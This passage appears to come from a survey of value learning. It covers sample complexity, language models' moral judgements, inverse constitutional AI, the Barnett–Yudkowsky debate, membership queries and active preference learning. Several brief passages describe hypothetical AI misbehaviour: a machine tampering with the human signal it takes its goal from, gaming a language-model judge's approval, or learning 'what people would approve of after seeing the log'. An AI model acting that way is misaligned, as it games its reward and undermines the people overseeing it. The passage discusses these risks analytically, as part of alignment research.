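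People rated a doctor who reported the fraud as no keener to help others than one who kept quiet, but every model rated the reporting doctor higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale. People also suspected more hostility when the doctor reported the fraud, while the models' ratings showed little or no consistent change. A learner that took its prior from these models would do well on cases like these four but might misjudge a case in which the informant clearly wanted to hurt a colleague.

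Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the sceptics have underestimated the models. They used a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Models' ordinary answers covered about 70 percent of these points. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to list points, as the philosophers had done, the lists covered 84 to 89 percent and included many relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

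This is good evidence that models know which considerations matter, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters did almost as well at listing points, covering 81 to 86 percent, although their ordinary answers covered only 53 to 58 percent. Even so, knowing the relevant considerations helps a value learner a lot, because it supplies a vocabulary that can make moral rules short, as feature Q did for the parity rule. The learner still has to find out how a particular judge combines the considerations.

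### Inferring one value from another

Someone who has never encountered a scorpion still doesn't want one in their bedroom. They have never behaved towards scorpions in a way that would reveal this, and their other choices only hint at it. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) uses the term *value generalization problem* for the difficulty of inferring people's other values from the ones they have shown. He proposes that most values serve more basic ones. People want to be healthy and unhurt, and they believe that scorpions sting, so an observer who knows this can infer that they don't want a scorpion nearby.

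His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of another outcome, xᵢ. Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She believes that a vaccination cuts her risk from 10 to 4 percent and doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake. The vaccination is then worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her.

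The inference also works backwards. If Miriam accepts a vaccination despite time and discomfort that she values at −3, avoiding flu must be worth at least 3/0.06 = 50 to her. A learner that doesn't represent the link between vaccination and flu could conclude that she likes being vaccinated, as with the patient who seemed to enjoy an unpleasant treatment.

This structure could save many judgements. Suppose someone values 1,000 outcomes only for their effects on ten basic ones, and the learner knows what the person believes those effects are. The value of each outcome is then a weighted sum of the same ten unknown numbers, so ten suitable numerical valuations determine all 1,000. De Font-Reaulx points out that the method extends to catastrophes that have never happened, because they would destroy things people are already known to care about.

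But the learner needs to know the person's beliefs. If Miriam thinks the vaccination cuts her risk by only one percentage point, accepting it shows that avoiding flu is worth at least 300 to her. De Font-Reaulx also assumes that people reason sensibly from basic values to derived ones, which brings back the problem of unknown errors. And the method can't help when a new case raises doubts about a basic value. For example, people's wish for happiness doesn't settle whether a lifeless imitation of a happy person has any value.

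### A few dimensions of value

A 2026 proposal, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, goes further and suggests that human values can be learned only because evolution squeezed human motivation through a small number of channels. If so, a learner would have to estimate perhaps ten weights instead of 1,000. The proposal estimates the saving from a bound by Abbeel and Ng on the number of demonstrations that are enough for a learner to do nearly as well as an expert:

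m ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ)/(ε(1 − γ))².

With a discount rate γ of 0.99, a permitted loss in total reward ε of 0.1 and a permitted probability of failure δ of 0.05, the bound gives about 21 billion demonstrations for k = 1,000 features and about 120 million for k = 10, which is about 180 times fewer.

The proposal misreads Abbeel and Ng's bound when it concludes that learning complex values would take at least 20 billion samples. Abbeel and Ng prove that this many demonstrations are enough, and far fewer may do. The proposal also describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10 percent, but the total reward can reach 100 at this discount rate, so the tolerance is only 0.1 percent of the maximum. Allowing a loss of 10 percent of the maximum reduces the two sample counts to about 2.1 million and 12,000. The ratio between them stays the same, so that part of the argument still holds.

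The proposal suggests testing whether people's values have about ten dimensions. If they do, a model's ability to predict someone's comparisons should improve quickly at first and then level off after roughly 150 comparisons. The proposal doesn't report running this test. A levelling-off would be ambiguous, because predictions also stop improving when a rare but important feature never appears in the comparisons.

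A commenter on the proposal objects that having few dimensions is different from having a short description. A language model may represent "elephant" as a single direction in its activations, but no one could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction is meaningful only because the rest of the model already contains knowledge about elephants, and the same is true of a direction that represents goodness. A small k therefore reduces the number of judgements needed only if the learner already has the right features, which it would have to get from text or another source.

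### Recovering principles in plain language

A learner with a good vocabulary can also try to state the judge's rule in words. In *constitutional AI*, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) works in reverse, starting from people's choices and looking for a short list of principles from which a language model can reconstruct them.

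The algorithm shows a language model one comparison at a time and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. It then tests each remaining principle on all the comparisons, discards those that rarely apply or predict the choices badly, and returns the best few.

A list of principles can be short because the model already knows what words like "polite" mean. There are about 83 billion ways to choose five principles from 400 candidates. By the bound for finite hypothesis classes, 563 judgements would be enough to find, with 95 percent confidence, a list that gets at most 5 percent of judgements wrong. This assumes that one of the lists is exactly right and that the model applies it without mistakes, but real choices are much messier.

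On a public set of human comparisons, GPT-4o did about as well with a recovered constitution as without one, because its own preferences already matched people's closely. Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels to test whether the method could learn preferences GPT-4o didn't already have.

| Comparisons used to find the principles | Agreement with reversed labels, using the constitution | Without a constitution |
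|---|---|---|
| 65 | 66% | 27% |
| 324 | 61% | 34% |

The constitutions clearly helped on comparisons that the algorithm hadn't seen. But a learner that always reversed GPT-4o's usual choice would have agreed with 73 percent of the labels in the smaller experiment and 66 percent in the larger one. GPT-4o's prior, combined with the fact that the labels were reversed, therefore predicted the labels more accurately than the constitutions did. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance on the reversed labels, even with the constitutions that GPT-4o had written.

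Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well and that their method can't show which principles people used. Some constitutions recovered from the original labels included instructions to prefer wordy or redundant answers. The judges probably had no such rule in mind. They may have wanted thorough answers, which tend to be long. If every thorough answer in the data is long, "choose the longer answer" and "choose the more thorough answer" fit equally well, as feature 14 fitted the first six verdicts. The two rules can lead to different choices when a machine pads its answers.

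Written principles are useful because a person can read them and tell the learner whether the rule itself is right, which isolated judgements never do. Someone who sees "choose the longer answer" can reject it at once, without waiting for a case in which it fails. But this only works if the person notices the problem, and two people may interpret a word like "thorough" differently.

### Was identifying values easier than expected?

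The success of language models has started an argument about older claims that human values would be hard to learn. Matthew Barnett makes the optimistic case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). According to Barnett, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *The Value Learning Problem*, saw two difficulties. The first was writing down a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person can. The second was getting a machine to care about that function. Barnett thinks GPT-4 came close to solving the first. Anyone can describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer.

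Barnett argues that people can get GPT-4's knowledge of human values by asking for it, without claiming that GPT-4 cares about those values. He says MIRI's researchers once expected even getting this knowledge to be hard, and cites a remark by Soares that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He had been talking about the machine's own preferences. He thought the complexity of human values matters because designers have to get those values into the machine's preferences by methods that are unreliable even for simple things. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be a real part of the device but aren't what makes it hard to build. Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim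 Yudkowsky was rebutting.

The two positions are more compatible than the tone of the exchange suggests. Barnett is largely right that, in ordinary cases, a learner can find out what people value, and Yudkowsky's reply doesn't dispute this. A learner that can consult a language model needs far fewer judgements than one that starts from scratch. But accurate predictions of what people value don't establish whether a machine would act on those values.

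Other commenters disagreed about how much the new knowledge helps. One objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. Another replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system and use everything the system knows.

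According to another comment, as a model's knowledge of the world grows, human values become easier to specify in terms of what the model knows, but so do wrong goals. Under a prior that favours short descriptions, only the difference in length between two descriptions matters. If a wrong goal fits the data equally well and its description is 3 bits shorter, the learner will favour it by 8 to 1, whether the descriptions are about 100 bits long or about 50. "What people would approve of after seeing the log" might be such a goal, since it can be simpler than "what people want" and agrees with it whenever the log records everything relevant.

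### From ordinary cases to strange ones

Barnett's standard is the judgement of an average person. A model could meet it on nearly every question people ask and still fail on the rare cases a powerful optimiser would search for. Schröder and colleagues altered the actions being judged and showed that a model's agreement with people can drop when a case is only slightly unfamiliar, at least in older models.

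The classic warnings about fragile values concern someone who writes a description of human values by hand and forgets an essential part, such as consciousness. A system that has learned from a huge number of examples makes different mistakes. Someone describing a face by hand might leave out the nostrils, but a program trained on photographs would almost certainly include them. A learned system's errors may therefore be less disastrous than those in the warnings. How much less disastrous depends on how hard the system optimises, and tests on ordinary questions can't measure the difference.

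In some strange cases there may be no human verdict to predict, because people haven't worked out what they think. A model's confident answer would then come entirely from its prior, and no judge could confirm it.

### A complicated value function and a simple way to learn it

A value function can be very complicated even if the procedure for learning it is simple. In Arbital's *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, Yudkowsky thinks that any full description of what people want from the future would be long, but that a program that infers what they want from observations of them might be short. He sees no strong reason to expect such a program to be complicated, at least for limited tasks.

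One comment on the low-dimensional proposal gives a rough upper limit for the complexity of human values. A language model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 64 billion bits and contains a decent approximation of human ideas about goodness, along with a great deal else. Even if only 1 percent of those bits were needed, the bound for finite classes would give about 9 billion judgements at 5 percent error. No judge could provide that many, so most of the information has to come from elsewhere, and text is the obvious source.

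Asking a language model what people would want is a short procedure, but Yudkowsky explains why short procedures of this kind may not be safe. A machine that takes its goal from a signal people send can gain by tampering with the signal, much as the machine in Armstrong and Mindermann's example could gain by changing what a person pursues. People also make mistakes when the question is complicated, and some plans go wrong in ways that nobody notices until it is too late. Yudkowsky writes that nobody has proposed a procedure that avoids these problems, even in principle. A machine rewarded for a language model's approval has a similar incentive to find descriptions that the model misjudges.

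## Choosing which cases and environments to ask about

So far the learner has mostly been unable to choose its cases. If it can construct a case and ask for a judgement on it, computer scientists call the question a *membership query*. Such queries make some of the earlier problems easy but hardly affect others.

The judge in the earlier example accepts a case if it has an odd number of the features 3, 7 and 12. A learner that knows only that the judge follows a parity rule on the 20 features, or the reverse of one, needs 21 questions to identify the rule. It first asks about the case with none of the features, which the judge rejects because zero is even. It then asks about the 20 cases that have exactly one feature. The judge accepts the ones with feature 3, 7 or 12 and rejects the other 17, so exactly those three features matter. No method can guarantee success with fewer questions, because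 there are 2²¹ candidate rules and each yes/no answer may leave at least half of the remaining ones.

Choosing cases saves few judgements here, since 26 random cases would also identify the rule with 95 percent confidence. It helps more when the judge makes mistakes, because a chosen case can isolate a feature, so the learner doesn't have to combine many unreliable verdicts.

Suppose each of the judge's answers has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong. The learner can ask each of the 21 questions 11 times, 231 questions in all, and take the majority answer. A majority of 11 is wrong about three times in 10,000, so the chance of any mistake among the 21 majorities is about 0.6 percent. With 1,000 features, asking each of 1,001 questions 19 times keeps the total risk below 1 percent, and the computer only has to count answers. If the learner also knows that at most ten features matter,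 it can use an error-correcting code to choose 100 questions and ask each 13 times. With these 1,300 questions, it avoids a search through candidate rules that would take 8 million years.

*Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* proves a similar contrast for a wider family of hidden structures. If noisy parity is hard, no polynomial-time learner can find even a rough description of the structure from random samples alone. A polynomial-time learner that can also make membership queries can find one, as long as the structure's complexity stays fixed.

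### Mistakes that repeat

Asking again works only if the judge might answer differently. A judge who misreads a case the same way every time will give the same wrong verdict 11 times. If this happens on the case with only feature 5, the learner will conclude that feature 5 matters and become more confident with each repeated answer.

The learner can ask about pairs instead. It draws a random case, asks for the verdict, adds or removes feature 5, and asks again. If both verdicts are right, they differ exactly when feature 5 matters. If the judge is always wrong on a fixed 10 percent of possible cases, at most 20 percent of such pairs mislead the learner. Taking the majority result from 25 pairs then gives the wrong answer less than four times in 10,000.

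The same random case can be paired with each of its 20 one-feature variants, so 25 random cases and their variants (525 questions) are enough to identify the relevant features with more than 99 percent probability, no matter which cases the judge gets wrong.

Simple voting loses its guarantee once the judge is wrong on a quarter of the cases, because half of the pairs may then mislead. Goldreich and Levin's 1989 algorithm avoids this limit. It runs in polynomial time whatever the pattern of errors, provided that all cases are equally common (Karchmer, 2023, *Agnostic Membership Query Learning with Nontrivial Savings*). It finds a parity rule that agrees with the judge almost as often as the best parity rule does.

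But if the judge always overlooks feature 12, every pair will indicate that feature 12 doesn't matter. No choice of cases can show whether the judge doesn't value the feature or consistently fails to notice it.

### Searching along a scale

Suppose a judge accepts a medical procedure if its chance of success is above some cut-off, and a learner wants to know the cut-off to within one percentage point. If the chances of success are drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 100 percent, the learner can use the lowest one the judge accepted as its estimate. This estimate is off by more than a point only if no case fell in the one-point band above the cut-off. The learner needs 299 cases to bring the probability of that below 5 percent.

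A learner that chooses its questions can start by asking about 50 percent and halve the remaining range with each answer. After seven questions the range is 100/128, or about 0.8 percentage points. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) uses cut-offs like this as its opening example. The number of cases needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε if they are random, but only as ln(1/ε) if the learner chooses them.

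A teacher who knows the cut-off needs two examples, one slightly below it and one slightly above. The *teaching dimension* of a hypothesis class is the number of examples such a teacher needs to teach the hardest rule in the class. The next table compares the three ways of learning when the judge never errs. In the second and third rows, the features of the random cases are set by fair coin tosses.

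| What the learner knows in advance | Random cases, 95% confidence | Chosen questions, worst case | Teacher's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a cut-off on a scale (wanted to within 1%) | 299 | 7 | 2 |
| One of 20 features decides | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| The rule is a parity rule on 20 features | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly one of 100 cases is acceptable | 299 | 99 | 1 |

In the last row, the learner can do little better than try the cases one by one, while a teacher can point to the right one. Wang and Dughmi prove a similar result for rules that accept everything between two points on a scale. If the accepted range can be very narrow, a learner that chooses its own questions still faces a search that grows as 1/ε. Rare exceptions to a moral rule cause the same difficulty, because the learner is unlikely to ask about an exception unless it already suspects where the exception lies. A person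 who knows of the exception can tell the learner about it.

The number of questions a learner needs also depends on whether it can construct cases or only pick from those that have occurred. Suppose the judge scores an act for honesty and for kindness, and accepts it if a weighted sum of the scores is high enough. The boundary between acceptable and unacceptable acts is then a straight line on a chart of the two scores. If the available cases lie on a circle, a line can cut off any single one of them, so a learner limited to those cases may again have to try them one by one. Wang and Dughmi explain that a learner who can ask about points off the circle needs only about ln(1/ε) questions.

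Halving the range is quick because the learner assumes there is a single cut-off. Suppose the judge accepts everything between 30 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 and rejects the rest. The learner asks about 50, is told it is acceptable, and from then on asks only about lower numbers. After seven questions it puts the cut-off at about 30 and wrongly accepts everything above 60, which is 40 percent of the scale. Ten random cases would have exposed the mistake with 99 percent probability. A learner that chooses its questions should therefore use some of them on random cases as a check.

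### Choosing comparisons

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues applied the idea to pairwise choices in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). Their program designs two driving manoeuvres and asks a person which is better. It keeps a weight on every candidate reward function. After each answer, it multiplies each weight by the probability that someone with that reward function would have given the same answer. It then looks for the pair expected to remove the most weight, whichever answer the person gives.

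Bıyık and colleagues pointed out a flaw in this criterion in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019). If the two manoeuvres are identical, every candidate predicts each answer with probability one half. Either answer then halves the total weight, which is the most that any pair is guaranteed to remove, but the learner finds out nothing. Choosing the pair with the highest expected information avoids this, because identical manoeuvres give no information.

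A comparison reveals more when its outcome is uncertain, but Liu and colleagues show that it also reveals more when the options' features differ a lot. If two options differ by d in one feature, the information about that feature's weight is p(1 − p)d², where p is again the probability of picking the better option. With a true weight of 1, the information is 0.20 at d = 1, peaks at 0.44 at d = 2.4, and falls to 0.17 at d = 5. The most informative question about a single feature is therefore one where the person picks the better option about 92 percent of the time.

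The learner can learn much more from a trade-off. Suppose one option is better by 10 on the first feature and worse by 10 on a second feature, which has the same weight. The choice is then even, and if the learner already knows the second weight, the information about the first is 0.25 × 10² = 25, or 57 times the earlier maximum. The most informative questions are therefore those in which large differences between the options nearly cancel out. People also change their minds most on these questions.

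Liu and colleagues also describe methods that choose whom to ask. If one judge's choices follow the values twice as reliably as another's, asking the first judge to compare two almost equally good options gives four times as much information. But these methods usually assume that everyone has the same values, so a person with unusual values can look like an unreliable judge, and the method will stop asking them.

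In simulations, choosing questions carefully greatly reduces the number needed when the assumptions hold. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) counts the questions needed to predict preferences with 10 percent error in a simulated human–robot system. The count was 958 with random questions, 563 with questions chosen for their expected information, and 413 with a method called Boundary Lookahead. At two minutes a question, Boundary Lookahead would save a person about 18 hours compared with random questions. However, with a reward model that only added up weighted features, even Boundary Lookahead never reached 10 percent error. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the number of labels its selection method needs and reports consistent improvements over earlier methods.

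Results with real people and language models are less encouraging. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used artificial judges that always preferred the higher reward. In a further test with labels from many real people, no method predicted the labels well, and none did better with chosen comparisons than with random ones.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by AI judges. Choosing the comparisons brought almost no improvement over picking them at random, and each round took about 20 times as long. They suggest that the models had already learned so much that any varied sample of their own answers was informative enough. The main benefit of choosing was stability. One small model sometimes lost much of its general ability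 when trained on random pairs, but not when trained on chosen ones.

This is limited evidence against choosing comparisons, because Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method. It picks the prompts the model is least sure how to answer, then the pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward. By Liu and colleagues' formula, a large difference makes the judgement predictable and the comparison less informative, unless the estimate is badly wrong.

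### Teaching by demonstration

A person who knows what they want can also choose which behaviour to demonstrate. In the three-square corridor, someone who starts next to the coffee machine and stays there reveals only that r₂ ≤ r₃. If they start on square 1 and walk to the machine, they reveal both inequalities, which is all that an optimal walker's behaviour can reveal in that corridor.

Brown and Niekum turned this into an algorithm in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The algorithm lists the inequalities that the best policy implies, drops those that follow from others, and then repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most remaining inequalities. The last step is the standard approximate method for *set cover*, the problem of covering a list with as few sets as possible.

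*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to other kinds of feedback and to several environments. With five randomly chosen items of each kind of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards most, because each one implies that the chosen action is at least as good as every alternative at every step, while a comparison gives only one inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the rewards most. For example, a judge who compares courses of action can show whether square 1 is better than square 2, which the walker never shows.

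The algorithm first picks environments that reveal different inequalities, then picks feedback within them that is informative and easy to provide. With the same budget, the rewards it learned led to much lower regret in new environments than rewards learned from uniformly chosen feedback.

The demonstrators don't have to be perfect if the learner knows how far each might fall short of the best choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives each demonstrator a stated limit on how much value they lose. Suppose one person picks option A and loses at most 1, while another picks option B and loses at most 0.2. Then B is at most 1 better than A, and A is at most 0.2 better than B. A third person who picks A and loses at most 2 adds nothing about these two options. The paper gives an exact test for when a new demonstrator narrows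 the range of possible values. But if someone's stated limit is too low, that range may exclude the true values.

### The same person in different surroundings

Changing the environment can settle questions that more data from the old one can't. In the earlier treatment example, an ill person took a treatment on half of the days, and three sets of rewards explained this equally well. Suppose the observer watches the same person when the treatment doesn't work, or when the discount rate is 0.5 instead of 0.9. The table shows how often the person would take the treatment under each set of rewards.

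| Reward for waiting, for treatment | Original setting | Treatment doesn't work | Discount rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 6.24 | 50% | 99.8% | 96% |
| −1, −3.76 | 50% | 6% | 13% |
| −0.69, −0.69 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the person takes the useless treatment on 6 percent of days, the reward for treatment must be 2.76 below the reward for waiting. Only the second row satisfies both this condition and the original equation, treatment = 6.24 + 10 × waiting.

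Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out the general condition in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for a person who follows the maximum-causal-entropy model. As before, one environment leaves open any change of the form u(s) − γE[u(s′)]. Such a change stays hidden in two environments only if it has this form in both, so that

u(s) − γ₁E₁[u(s′)] = w(s) − γ₂E₂[w(s′)]

for every state and action, with some other function w. If this is possible only when u and w are constant, the two environments together fix the rewards up to a constant. In the treatment example, a hidden change adds 0.1u to waiting and u to treatment in the original setting, but the same amount to both when the treatment doesn't work. Both can be true only if u is zero. Being well always earns 0 here, so not even a constant remains open.

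A tiny difference between the environments satisfies the condition but isn't much use in practice. If the treatment works 99 percent of the time instead of always, the first set of rewards predicts treatment on 50.3 percent of days and the second on 49.9 percent. The observer would need to watch for about 160,000 days to tell them apart with 95 percent confidence.

A third environment can test the assumptions. If the person takes the useless treatment on 6 percent of days, the table predicts that they will take it on 13 percent of days at the lower discount rate. If the observer sees 80 percent instead, either the model of how the person plans is wrong or the person's rewards have changed. None of this helps an observer who makes no assumptions about the planner.

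### How many environments, and which ones

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh study a machine that encounters the same person in a series of tasks, and find that it needs only a few tasks if it can design them. Suppose every state has an unknown reward between 0 and 1, and the machine can set up tasks in which the person may either stay in a state or leave it for a known reward. The person shows what they would do in every state, so a single task answers one yes/no question about every state. Each task can halve the range of possible rewards for every state, so seven tasks locate every reward to within 0.01, however many states there are.

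When someone else picks the tasks, the machine acts on the person's behalf and sees a demonstration only after it has done noticeably worse than the person would have. The number of such mistakes has an upper limit that grows with the number of features, but only logarithmically with the required accuracy. The machine may never learn the whole reward function, because the tasks may never depend on some parts of it.

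In practice, a laboratory has a fixed set of environments. In Villin and colleagues' method, the learner first observes the person once in each environment, repeating this until it has a rough estimate of the rewards. It then picks the environment whose best policy depends most on what it still doesn't know. They prove that the remaining loss falls roughly as 1/n after n demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. The guarantee assumes that the features are known and that the model correctly describes how the person plans. Part of the loss in a new environment may never disappear if it depends on rewards that none of the available environments reveal.

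The tests used sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals. A version that chose its mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with the proven guarantee needed about 60 to catch up, so its initial phase of taking the mazes in turn seems longer than necessary.

The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated person then wandered at random, which showed that the reachable squares were all equally good. Choosing among environments made no difference when they were all equivalent. When they were all about equally different, the learner chose each about equally often. Choosing helped most when a few environments were unlike the rest.

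Different kinds of data can complement each other in the same way. Skalse and colleagues call two sources *incomparable* if each can rule out some reward functions that the other can't, and prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either alone. For example, a person's error-free ranking of a safe option and a gamble's possible outcomes doesn't show whether they consider the gamble worth taking. If we only see them take the gamble, we know that it is worth more to them on average than the safe option, but not which outcome they were hoping for. The two observations together tell us both. Skalse and colleagues add that most sources have similar ambiguities within one environment, so collecting data from several environments is a more promising way to reduce them.

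### Rules that stay hard to find

Membership queries make parity rules easy to learn, but they don't make all short rules easy. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1995), Angluin and Kharitonov proved that if certain problems behind public-key ciphers are hard, no polynomial-time learner can predict the verdicts of general "and/or/not" formulas, even with membership queries. They also proved that if sufficiently secure one-way functions exist, membership queries don't affect whether rules that list sufficient grounds (DNF) can be learned in polynomial time. Roughly, an informative case can carry a digital signature. The learner can't forge signatures, so every new case it constructs gets an uninformative answer.

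*Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) examines which connectives make formulas hard to learn. Formulas that use only "and", only "or" or only parity are learnable. Under cryptographic assumptions, formulas with richer sets of connectives are hard to learn even with membership queries.

Getting more information from each answer can help when asking more questions doesn't. In a *contrastive query*, the judge gives a verdict and names a contrasting case with the opposite verdict. *Learning Shuffle Ideals with Membership Queries and Contrastive Examples* (2026) proves that such queries are strictly more powerful than membership queries. If only one case in 100 is acceptable, an answer that rejects one case and names the acceptable one replaces up to 99 questions.

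### How much people and machines must exchange

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and machines have to communicate to agree about a set of objectives, even if everyone reasons perfectly. There are N participants and M objectives, each a function that gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The participants start with different beliefs and information about the state. They agree when, with high probability, their expected scores differ by at most ε on every objective. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

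MN² log(1/ε)

bits, whatever method they use. For a narrower class of methods, the bound also grows with the number of possible states multiplied by the distance between the participants' initial beliefs.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, but the general bound supports this only if the number of objectives is enormous. For one person, one machine, ten objectives and an accuracy of 1 percent, the bound is about 270 bits, ignoring constants. Answering that many yes/no questions at ten seconds each would take less than an hour. The bound also describes a worst case, which Nayebi proves by constructing suitable objectives and beliefs. If 1,000 human values derive from ten basic ones, people and machines may need to exchange much less information than in the worst case.

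The bound also doesn't measure the added difficulty of learning an unknown value function. The perfect reasoners in the theorem already have the same scoring functions and disagree only about the state of the world.

### Questions that people can't answer well

Some of the most informative cases for a learner make no sense to a person. The 21 questions include a case with only one feature. If feature 12 is "the permission was obtained by lying", it can't be the only feature, since there must also have been a permission. Baum and Lang ran into this problem in 1992, when their program constructed images of handwritten characters and asked people to label them. Many of the images were blends that didn't look like any character. Starting from a real case and changing one feature usually gives a more natural question, but it can't reach the strange situations in which a powerful optimiser might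 look for the best outcome.

If people choose the cases instead, they may choose badly. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed "even numbers that go up by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12, which also fitted. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so a triple such as 1, 2, 3 would have refuted their guess. Only six students found the rule without first announcing a wrong one.

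Klayman and Ha defended the students' strategy in 1987. Testing cases that should fit the guess is a good way to find mistakes when the guess is too broad, but it fails in Wason's task because the guess is too narrow. Someone who teaches a machine with examples can make the same mistake by showing only acceptable cases, from which the machine can't infer how far the rule extends.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues examined the further difficulties that moral questions add in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024). Methods that choose questions usually assume that a person's preferences stay the same whatever the order of the questions, that the hypothesis class contains something close to the person's rule, and that the answers aren't too noisy. In simulations that broke these assumptions, choosing the questions sometimes worked no better than asking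 at random, and sometimes worse. One reason is that each question depends on the earlier answers, so an early mistake can send the learner to the wrong cases. A judge who errs 10 percent of the time has a better than even chance of giving at least one wrong answer in seven questions, and when the learner is looking for a cut-off, a wrong first answer leaves it in the wrong half of the scale for good. Choosing the questions still worked well in the simulations when the noise and instability were small and the hypothesis class was roughly right.
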